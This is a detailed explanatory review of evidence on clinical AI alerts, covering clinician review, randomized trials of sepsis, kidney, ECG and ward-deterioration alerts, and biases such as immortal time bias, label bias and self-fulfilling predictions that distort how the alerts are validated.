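Clinicians lost 12 percentage points of accuracy when they saw the wrong advice, and withholding it recovered five of them. Unneeded treatment fell back to its original level, but clinicians left out needed treatments just as often as when they saw the advice, and significantly more often than without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, or the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. In respiratory failure, undertreatment may be more dangerous than overtreatment.

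Prior experience with decision-support tools may limit omissions when the AI withholds advice. Omissions rose by only 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used such tools in practice, compared with 13 points among the other 181. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 10 points among physicians. The researchers did not test these differences for significance, and the experienced group contained more physicians and older clinicians.

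The experiment has some weaknesses. The researchers compared each AI group's results with the cases without AI, but not with the other group's results, so the five-point recovery is less certain than the original loss. Everyone did the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline in both groups. Participants also knew that no real patient depended on their answers.

However, the researchers already knew the right diagnoses, so they could choose what to withhold more accurately than any hospital could expect to. Real software has to estimate its own uncertainty, and it will show some wrong advice with high confidence. Unrequested alerts raise a further problem when the model is uncertain. Clinicians may take silence as reassurance, but sending a message without a verdict adds to the number of alerts.

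### Regulation that does not count on review

*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that Price wants the FDA and bodies such as CHAI to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians. Experts would check random samples of its output after it goes on sale. The FDA already doubts that clinicians have time to review urgent advice, but its policy for less urgent software still depends partly on their review. Price's test would be hard to pass. The original Epic sepsis model would fail it, because acting on every alert would mean treating about seven patients without sepsis for each patient with it.

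Price expects clinicians to stay in the loop for a long time in many settings, and wants hospitals to define their role narrowly. Explaining a result kindly to a patient, for example, is a different job from checking that it is accurate. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight and, according to *Beyond Automation*, makes hospitals choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Duke Health's *Comment* reports a similar proposal that also lists time to assess the output. Based on the figures above, hospitals would find that condition the hardest to meet.

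Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues go further in an August 2026 JAMA essay, arguing that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will probably make the results worse, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). They cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which adding a person helped only when the person was already better than the AI. But most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, and the argument does not apply to an alert that is worse than the clinicians it interrupts, as the original Epic model probably was.

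### Information only the clinician has

Defenders of review can point out that clinicians reject a good deal of wrong advice. In the selective-prediction experiment, a clinician who followed all 28 predictions would have been right about 10% of the time. Clinicians who saw the predictions were right 50% of the time, so they must have rejected roughly half of the wrong ones. They would have done better without the advice, but patients would have fared far worse if the software had acted alone.

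Clinicians also know facts that are missing or wrong in the record. The override reasons that Poly and colleagues collected include an incorrect allergy entry, an out-of-date medication list, and a patient who had already taken the drug without trouble. Improving the model would not correct these alerts, because the fault lies in the data it receives. If a doctor reports that an allergy entry is wrong, the hospital can correct it so that the same false alarm won't interrupt the patient's next prescriber.

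## Do alerts improve patient outcomes in trials?

Clinicians reject some wrong alerts but also dismiss some right ones, so an alert's accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it helps patients. Trials can test this directly, and their results differ by condition. Alerts for kidney injury have changed care without reducing deaths. Sepsis alerts speed up treatment, and one also reduced deaths in a large randomized trial. Two other randomized trials found fewer deaths with alerts based on heart tracings and on nurses' records. Much of the remaining encouraging evidence comes from comparisons that could show a benefit even if the alert did nothing.

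### Kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. Doctors detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The alerts are rule-based and typically use the standard diagnostic criteria, firing when creatinine rises by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reaches 1.5 times its lowest value in the past week. An alert that applies these criteria properly is almost always right, so these trials test whether a correct alert helps patients.

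In the first large randomized trial, published in 2015, software paged the doctor and pharmacist of 1,201 patients at a US hospital and sent no alert for 1,192 others. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the pages changed neither treatment nor survival. The odds ratio for death was 1.16, where a value above 1 means more deaths with the alert. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.81 to 1.68. The trial was therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit or serious harm.

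*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals to care with or without an alert. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with an alert and 20.9% of those without one died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury. The relative risk, which is the risk with the alert divided by the risk without it, was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13).

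At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one, as Physician's Weekly reports. A difference in a subgroup can arise by chance. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), Wilson wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or been distracted, but said there was no clear cause. Still, seven extra deaths per 100 patients is too large a difference for similar hospitals to ignore.

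The alert may have failed because it identified a problem without giving advice on what to do about it. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert with advice at a teaching hospital in Nanjing, China. The software sent a message to the clinician's phone that recommended stabilizing the patient's circulation, stopping unnecessary drugs that harm the kidneys, and adjusting antibiotic doses. The message also gave a phone number for the kidney specialists. The analysis included 2,208 patients.

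| | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New intravenous fluids within 2 days | 83% | 62% |
| Urine test within 2 days | 36% | 13% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers within 3 days | 5% | 11% |
| Dialysis in hospital | 19% | 16% |
| Death within 28 days | 36% | 34% |

Clinicians clearly acted on the messages, but kidney function did not improve. The differences in dialysis and deaths were small enough to be due to chance. The software randomized 4,536 patients, but the researchers later excluded more than half of them, mostly because the software could not apply all the entry criteria. This weakens the trial, although the two groups still looked similar after the exclusions.

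Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Six were randomized, including the three above and a later US trial of 5,060 patients in which the alert came with recommendations. The relative risk of death with alerts was 0.96 (0.89 to 1.03), and the pooled data made a reduction of 10% or more unlikely. Patients with alerts were less likely to progress to a worse stage of kidney injury (relative risk 0.91, 0.84 to 0.99), but results differed between randomized and non-randomized studies, and the randomized trials alone were not enough to establish this benefit. Adding recommendations to the alert made no clear difference to deaths.

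Non-randomized studies have been much more favourable. Li and colleagues counted ten before their own trial, and seven reported better patient outcomes. A Brazilian study, *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, reported lower mortality after a hospital introduced an alert with a set of recommended treatments. The three randomized trials that Li and colleagues counted showed less benefit and some signs of harm. The alerts were similar, so the study designs probably explain much of the difference. This is a reason to be cautious about alerts for other conditions where most of the evidence is not randomized.

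### Sepsis

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of sepsis alerts, with 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the relative risk of death was 0.81 (0.71 to 0.91), or about a fifth lower with an alert. (A table in the paper gives the relative risk as 0.71, evidently by mistake.) Only one of the 22 studies was randomized, and ten used non-electronic alerts, such as an announcement to the department's staff.

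Most of the other studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced its alert. This comparison can mislead if the alert changes who gets the diagnosis. Suppose that before the alert, doctors diagnose 100 patients with sepsis and 20 die. The alert then leads them to diagnose 25 milder cases as well, all of whom would have recovered without the diagnosis. Although the alert has saved nobody, 20 of 125 diagnosed patients now die, so mortality has dropped from 20% to 16%, a relative risk of 0.80. Several of the pooled studies identified patients by their recorded diagnoses, so their results could have this error.

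Kim and colleagues rated 16 of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias, which seems generous. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI tools in live use and rated the non-randomized ones with the same method. It interprets a low risk of bias to mean that a study is comparable to a well-run randomized trial, and none of its three non-randomized studies met that standard.

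The one randomized trial in the sepsis meta-analysis involved 598 patients at a single US emergency department. The software flagged the patient's record and messaged a pharmacist. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for patients whose alerts were not shown. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The model was a proprietary logistic regression whose inputs included clinicians' orders, a weakness it shared with the original Epic model. A model with that weakness can apparently still speed up treatment when somebody has the job of acting on its alerts.

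At a hospital in Thailand, researchers randomly assigned emergency department shifts to use either alerts from a machine-learned model, shown on a shared screen, or a conventional rule-based alert. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour on the machine-learning shifts and 60.1% on the others. The median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter on the machine-learning shifts (46 minutes versus 50). The staff were already fast, so a better alert could not save much time. The trial did not show whether more patients survived.

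The largest trial is SCREEN, in Saudi Arabia. Its alert used a simple rule based on three bedside signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and reduced alertness. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how 45 wards in five hospitals began with the alert hidden and switched it on in random order, five wards every two months. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues published the results for about 60,000 patients in JAMA in December 2024. With the alert visible, staff ordered more lactate tests and fluids, and the adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93).

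This trial is the best evidence that a sepsis alert can save lives. As in any stepped-wedge trial, though, the result depends on how well the analysis separated the alert's effect from other changes over time. There were probably many such changes, because the trial ran during the pandemic and some of the wards took COVID-19 patients.

Two widely cited nonrandomized American studies found similar reductions. COMPOSER is a deep-learning model that alerts nurses but withholds alerts when a patient's data look unlike its training data. After two emergency departments introduced it, the death rate among 6,217 patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower (0.3 to 3.5) than the researchers predicted from earlier trends. Another improvement in care over the same months could have caused part of this reduction.

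TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom its researchers analysed, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, report that these patients also received antibiotics about 1.8 hours sooner. But the software sent an alert for every patient in the analysis, so the comparison is between patients whose clinicians responded promptly and those whose clinicians did not, with no group that went without alerts.

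### Risk of death from a heart tracing

In a Taiwanese trial of 15,965 newly admitted patients, a deep-learning model used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to predict who would die soon. The researchers randomized individual patients. For those in the alert group, the responsible doctor received the model's report, with a warning if the predicted risk was high. Taj and colleagues rated the trial as having a low risk of bias.

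Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or about one fewer death per 140 patients. If the groups were equal in size, the confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points, so the true benefit could be very small.

Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who died at about two-thirds the rate of similar patients whose doctors received no warning (hazard ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.90). Taj and colleagues treat this concentration in a subgroup as a reason for caution, but it could equally support the result, because a warning can only help the patients it is about, and the researchers had planned the analysis in advance. However, the same 39 doctors treated both groups, which could have made the alert look more or less effective than it was.

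Another Taiwanese trial used ECGs to find patients whose hearts pump too weakly. Among 13,631 inpatients, the alert raised new diagnoses from 1.1% to 1.5%, but deaths within 30 days barely differed (4.3% and 4.5%). A month may have been too short to show an effect, since much of the benefit of treating a weak heart comes later. The trial is also less reliable because the researchers assigned patients by record number and changed the main outcome they had registered.

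### Deterioration on hospital wards

Hospitals have tried many alerts for patients who are getting worse for any reason. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) reports on a UK system that automatically sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) before the system was introduced to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%) afterwards, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the system caused the fall.

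A larger American study had a better comparison group because a health system with 19 hospitals introduced its deterioration alert in stages, so researchers could compare hospitals that had it with those that did not yet have it. Specially trained nurses reviewed the hourly scores remotely and contacted the hospital's response team when they were concerned. Among 43,949 hospitalizations that reached the threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was lower at hospitals with the program (relative risk 0.84, 0.78 to 0.90). However, the hospitals did not adopt the program in random order, and the early ones may already have had better response teams.

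Randomized trials have given mixed results. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a trial called CoMET, in which showing each patient's predicted risk on a screen did not improve outcomes.

The CONCERN trial, which Sarah Rossetti and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, had a very different result. Its model uses nurses' records mainly to detect how closely they are watching a patient. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and at unusual times, and the model uses this pattern to give the whole team an hourly risk score, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial randomized 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died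 in hospital on units with the score, compared with 0.95% on the others, or one fewer death per 250 patients.

The review by Taj and colleagues covers studies up to May 2026 but omits CONCERN, so its conclusion that only one randomized trial of an AI alert had found lower mortality is too pessimistic. But a two-fifths drop in mortality is surprisingly large for a score that does not itself treat patients, and the CONCERN trial took place largely where the developers had built the model. Another health system should repeat the trial before anyone relies on an effect of that size.

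### Why answered alerts look better than they are

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a comparison can be flawed even when researchers plan it in advance. The study of cardiac arrest on general wards followed 35,627 admissions to a South Korean hospital for a year. The software, DeepCARS, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four vital signs. It sent alerts in 2,906 admissions. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these, and the researchers called the other 1,497 "usual care". Cardiac arrest occurred in 1.06% of the first group and 2.07% of the second, and in-hospital mortality was 1.70% and 2.74%, respectively.

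Comparing patients whose alerts were answered with patients whose alerts were not can show a benefit even when answering has no effect. Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 40 of them will have a cardiac arrest whether or not staff respond, 20 in the first 12 hours and 20 later. Staff never answer an alert until 12 hours after it fires, so the 20 patients with early arrests all count as unanswered. Staff then answer half of the remaining 980 alerts, and the later arrests split evenly between the two groups. The arrest rate is 2% (10 of 490) for answered alerts and 6% (30 of 510) for unanswered ones.

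| | Patients | Cardiac arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert answered | 490 | 10 | 2.0% |
| Alert not answered | 510 | 30 | 5.9% |

Answering alerts seems to have prevented two-thirds of arrests, although it prevented none. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because an alert counts as answered only if the patient has no arrest before the response. The Korean study's survival curves started at the response for patients whose alerts were answered but at the alert for the others, so they left out the hours the first group spent waiting.

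Patients whose alerts were answered can also differ from the rest in ways that affect their survival. The hospital's response team worked only on non-holiday weekdays from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m., or at most 55 of the week's 168 hours. Many alerts in the usual-care group came at other times, when fewer staff were available for any kind of care. The usual-care patients were also older and had been sicker on admission, although their warning scores were slightly better when the alert fired. Park and colleagues adjusted for age, admission score and several other factors, but they had no data on patients' other illnesses. Their further analyses gave similar results, but this is not very reassuring because those analyses divided patients into answered and unanswered groups in the same way.

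The TREWS result has a similar problem. Clinicians can confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are clear and the ward is quiet, but patients with confusing symptoms on a busy night are likely to wait longer and may do worse even if the delay itself does no harm. Taj and colleagues rated the study's risk of bias as serious for this reason.

A randomized trial avoids these biases if it follows every patient from the time of the alert and counts patients in the alert group even if nobody answered their alerts. This gives a less favorable estimate, but it is the one a hospital needs when deciding whether to install the software, because some of its alerts will go unanswered too.

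### What the successful alerts have in common

Alerts are more likely to improve outcomes when the condition is treatable. Antibiotics can cure the infection behind sepsis, but no drug reverses most acute kidney injury, so doctors mainly try to prevent further damage. This could explain why the Nanjing clinicians changed so much about their patients' care without improving kidney function. But an alert can be useful without naming a treatable condition. The Taiwanese ECG warning flagged only a high risk of death, and doctors had to find the cause themselves.

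A defined response may also help. Nurses in the 19-hospital program were assigned to review every high score, whereas CoMET only displayed a risk. With COMPOSER, patients got antibiotics sooner only when the nurse answering the alert indicated that she would notify the doctor immediately. Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomized trials in *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*. The 15 trials on prediction and decision support had mixed results, which the reviewers concluded depended on how well each tool fitted into clinicians' work. These comparisons are weak evidence, though, because the alerts differed in many other ways. The Nanjing messages failed despite including advice, and the ECG warnings succeeded even though they left the response to the doctor.

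Whether an alert gives doctors new information seems to explain the randomized results better. The Taiwanese model used ECG patterns that doctors cannot reliably see, whereas a creatinine rise is already in the laboratory results. CONCERN relies on clinicians' own behaviour, as the original Epic sepsis model partly did. But the Epic model often alerted doctors to a suspicion they already had, while CONCERN alerts them to a nurse's concern that they might otherwise not hear about for hours.

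SCREEN seems to contradict this, because its three signs were also in the record. But a nurse may chart a fast breathing rate at 3 a.m. that no doctor sees until the morning round. An alert's benefit depends on whether the person who can treat the patient already knows about the problem, which differs between hospitals and between night and day. The same alert could therefore save lives on a thinly staffed ward but add nothing where a doctor reviews every measurement.

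It may also help to target alerts at the patients who would benefit most instead of the sickest. *For Whom the Bell Tolls* describes a reanalysis of the 2015 kidney trial with uplift modelling, which estimates how much an alert would change each patient's outcome. The patients who seemed likely to benefit were older and more often women, had lower initial creatinine, and tended to develop kidney injury slowly. Doctors may miss such cases because the numbers still look fairly normal. The idea needs its own trial, because researchers who search old data for a group that benefited will often find one by chance.

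### How a correct alert can do harm

A correct alert can harm a patient by prompting the wrong treatment. For example, an alert triggered by rising creatinine can correctly identify failing kidneys without identifying the cause. If the patient is dehydrated, fluid helps. If a weak heart is not pumping enough blood to the kidneys, extra fluid can collect in the lungs.

Suppose 100 correct alerts for kidney injury lead doctors to give every patient fluids. The fluids lower the risk of death by 2 percentage points for 30 dehydrated patients, raise it by 4 points for 20 patients with heart or lung disease, and make no difference for the other 50. On average, they would prevent 0.6 deaths and cause 0.8. Making the alert more accurate would not fix this, because all 100 alerts were already correct. Doctors would have to work out which kind of kidney injury each patient had.

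The trials contain some hints of such harm. In the meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues, patients with alerts were more likely to have dialysis (relative risk 1.16, 1.05 to 1.28), or about nine more patients in every 1,000. Some of them may have needed dialysis and would not have received it without an alert. But dialysis can cause infections and dangerous drops in blood pressure, and there was no matching fall in deaths. Alerts with recommendations also reduced the use of certain blood pressure drugs by about a fifth. Pausing these drugs can protect an injured kidney, but many patients take them for heart failure and need someone to restart them.

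An alert about one patient can also harm another. If a doctor leaves a patient to respond to an alert about someone else, and the alert is correct but requires no action, the first patient waits. A trial that randomizes individual patients on the same ward may miss this harm, because the patient who waits could be in either group or outside the trial. Trials that randomize whole wards and count every death on them can detect it.

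### Is accuracy or the response more important?

Vendors compete on accuracy, while many researchers think that hospitals would gain more from improving what happens after an alert. Existing trials cannot settle this, because the successful and unsuccessful programs usually differed in both. A factorial trial could, by randomizing wards to one of four combinations:

| | Message to the ward only | Message plus a dedicated response team |
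|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | Group A | Group B |
| Machine-learned score | Group C | Group D |

The researchers would set the thresholds so that both alerts fired equally often. Otherwise the more accurate alert might seem better only because it fired more, or because it gave staff less work. They would also count deaths among all patients on each ward, since the two alerts would flag different people. If accuracy matters most, groups C and D should have fewer deaths than A and B. If the response matters most, B and D should have fewer deaths than A and C. Only group D might improve, because a better prediction helps little when no staff are free to act on it.

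Such a trial would need roughly 97,000 patients if 3% of patients die and the better alert or the better response would reduce this to 2.7%. It would need more to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward. Testing whether accuracy matters more when there is a response team could take four times as many. SCREEN and CONCERN each included about 60,000 patients, so a group of large health systems could at least test whether a better alert or a better response reduces deaths.

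Two trials used part of the design, changing the alert but not the response. One is the Thai trial, but its main outcome was time to antibiotics. The other is VITAL-MD, whose protocol Kim, Kim and colleagues published in October 2026. Four South Korean hospitals switched in random order from conventional warning scores to DeepCARS. They kept their existing response teams and set thresholds to keep the number of alerts about the same. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and the researchers expect results in 2027.

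VITAL-MD avoids the main flaw of the earlier Korean study because it compares periods with and without the software, whether or not staff answered the alerts. But it may be too small. The researchers planned for 7,002 patients with an alert and assumed that 6.7% would have a cardiac arrest under usual care, or about 470 arrests. In the earlier study, 1.6% of patients with an alert had a cardiac arrest, a rate that would give about 110. The protocol also requires that the hospitals had not used DeepCARS before, yet one of the four is Inha University Hospital, where the earlier study took place. Employees of the software's maker helped write both papers, so an independent analysis of the data would be valuable.

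None of these trials kept the alert the same and randomized the response. A hospital group that already has a sepsis or deterioration alert could run such a trial without buying new software, by giving a response team to a random half of its wards and comparing deaths.

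## When recorded outcomes mislead the validation

Few hospitals will run a randomized trial of every alert. Most will compare an alert's predictions with the outcomes later recorded in patients' records. Even when the records are accurate, this comparison can make a harmful alert look good or a useful one look bad.

### Labels that stand for something else

Developers train a model to predict a recorded outcome, called its label, and testers usually check the model against the same label. Some US health systems use risk scores to choose patients for extra-care programs with limited places. They want to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but records have no field for need, so developers often use future health-care costs as the label.

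Obermeyer and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm of this kind in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

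Testing the algorithm against costs would not have exposed the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the cost predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Suppose two patients have equally severe heart failure. One sees a cardiologist every month and costs $20,000 a year, while the other can't get appointments and costs $8,000. A model that predicts both figures perfectly would still rank the second patient as less in need.

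The remedy is a label closer to what the hospital cares about. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a more direct measure of need can improve both accuracy and fairness. A hospital may not need much data to compare labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions using 1,024 patients, 3% of its data. But chronic conditions are an imperfect label too. They enter the record only after a doctor diagnoses them, so patients who rarely see a doctor will still look healthier than they are.

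The dispute over billing codes was partly about who had sepsis, but a sepsis label can also be wrong about timing. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians at three medical centers read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert three hours before the patient meets that definition counts as an early warning, but it comes four hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. The real gap may be smaller, because people answering a survey about sepsis are already thinking of sepsis.

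### Predicting what clinicians already suspect

The original Epic model's AUROC fell below 0.5 when Kamran and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. Their other figures make the problem more concrete:

| Scores counted | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 38% | 8% |
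| Also before any sign of clinician suspicion | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations, so the earliest alerts were about as likely to be right as alerts on randomly chosen patients.

The model's use of clinicians' orders explains only part of this decline. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they excluded scores after the first sign of suspicion, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's decline might therefore have happened even if it hadn't used orders, because less information is available early in a hospital stay. The typical record contained 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion, compared with 79 when the patient met the sepsis criteria.

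In *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model. The model could improve outcomes even if its predictions are mostly redundant, because an alert can speed up care that a doctor was already considering. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study of the model that found no improvement in time to antibiotics.

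Their remedy is to apply the same exclusion when testing other models, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's revised model. Excluding scores after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not reduce the AUROC under Sepsis-3. This result offers limited reassurance, because Dutta and colleagues had dated the onset of Sepsis-3 to a culture or antibiotics, so the exclusion probably removed few scores.

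Excluding scores after the first lactate order made the test harder and lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. The revised model still did far better than the original had. But the result depends on which action is taken as a sign that the doctor has recognized the problem, and every choice is imperfect, because some doctors order lactate routinely and others worry about a patient for an hour before ordering anything.

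*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that hospitals first specify how they will use a model, then examine how its inputs and outcomes were generated, and finally test it under the conditions in which they will use it. For example, a hospital that wants a sepsis alert at triage should test it on what the record contains at triage, before any doctor has ordered a test.

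### Treatment that hides a correct prediction

Suppose an alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would deteriorate, as would 45 of the other 900. The alert prompts treatment that halves their risk, so 20 of the flagged patients deteriorate.

| | Nobody sees the alert | Clinicians act on the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 others | 45 | 45 |
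| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 31% |
| AUROC (flagged or not) | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The alert flagged the same patients in both columns and prevented 20 events, yet it looks much less accurate in the second. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatment may appear the least accurate. They add that clinicians may then lose trust in a model that is helping their patients.

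*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated an alert whose true accuracy never changed. When the alert raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the positive predictive value by about 65%.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that beneficial treatment might help explain the original Epic model's poor result in the Michigan test. But Kamran and colleagues note that the Michigan team had left out hospitalizations in which the software could have sent a live alert. When Kamran and colleagues included those hospitalizations in their own analysis, they found almost the same AUROC. Treatment prompted by the alerts is therefore unlikely to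 explain the poor result.

Retraining a model on misleading outcomes can harm patients. In the example above, a model retrained on the new records would give the flagged patients a risk of 20%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the software stops sending alerts for these patients, they don't get the extra treatment, and the number who deteriorate returns to 40.

I.M. Matters (2023) reports a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in which a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. A new mortality model also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when an alert for kidney injury was already in use, because the kidney alert had changed the outcomes in the training data.

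Better monitoring will not help if it tracks only accuracy. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They want hospitals to use formal statistical tests for changes in the data and for declining performance. With enough patients, such a test would correctly detect the example's fall in AUROC from 0.70 to 0.61. If the hospital switched off the alert because of that result, it would lose the alert's benefit.

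### Predictions that fulfil themselves

Treatment can also make a harmful model look accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumor's growth rate, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumors, who usually live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the center withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

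Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors and 40 with fast-growing tumors survived six months. Under the new policy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumors still survive, but only 20 with fast-growing tumors do. Although 20 more patients die, the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the groups.

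Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting with these conditions:

- The treatment, the outcome and the patient feature that the model uses each have only two possible values.
- Before the model, doctors treated everyone or nobody.
- With the model, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold, which includes one group and excludes the other.
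- The mix of patients does not change.

If treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely in either group, the AUROC will stay the same or rise after deployment. When the outcome is survival, a policy of reserving a beneficial treatment for patients with the best outlook will therefore always pass a test of AUROC. If doctors previously treated everyone, the policy harms any excluded group that the treatment was helping, even if the model was highly accurate on past records.

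A change in AUROC can therefore mean harm or benefit, depending on what doctors did before. The table applies where the model changed patients' outcomes:

| Patients treated under the model | Patients treated before | AUROC rises | AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | None | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk | All | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk | None | Benefit | Harm |
| Low-risk | All | Harm | Benefit |

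Hospitals can rarely apply this table directly, because doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model was introduced. The researchers leave that case, and models with continuous inputs, to future work.

They also proved that, in the same setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Either doctors made the same treatment decisions as before, or the changes they made had no effect. A vendor's assurance that an alert stayed well calibrated in use is therefore not evidence that the alert helped. But in practice, a useful alert that affects few patients might not change calibration noticeably.

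The mathematics is stronger than the evidence that this happens in real hospitals. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, although doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. In the researchers' simulations, harmful self-fulfilling policies arose without extreme treatment effects, and some raised the AUROC by more than 0.1. Balcarcel and colleagues describe another hypothetical case, involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient who has had a stem-cell transplant. Doctors withhold ECMO because the chance is below their 10% cutoff, and the patient dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance of survival.

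Most alerts are meant to prompt more treatment, so they are less prone to this failure than models used for rationing. But if a deterioration alert leads to a harmful treatment that puts the patient in intensive care, the alert will count as correct in the test.

A sepsis alert can also cause the recorded outcome it predicts. Some definitions of sepsis count an order for cultures or antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. If the alert prompts the order, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may meet the definition.

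### Silent trials and withheld alerts

In a silent trial, doctors don't see the alerts, so the alerts can't change the outcomes used to test them. The trial measures risk under ordinary care, including the treatment doctors give without the alert. That is usually the right comparison, since the alert would be added to ordinary care. But a silent trial does not correct a bad label, and the model gets credit for predictions doctors had already made unless analysts exclude scores produced after that point.

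In the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, Associate Professor McCradden says she would like silent trials to become mandatory when adopting AI tools in medicine. She leads Project CANAIRI, which is developing the guidance these trials lack. Even with good guidance, a hospital that already uses an alert would have to switch it off to run a silent trial.

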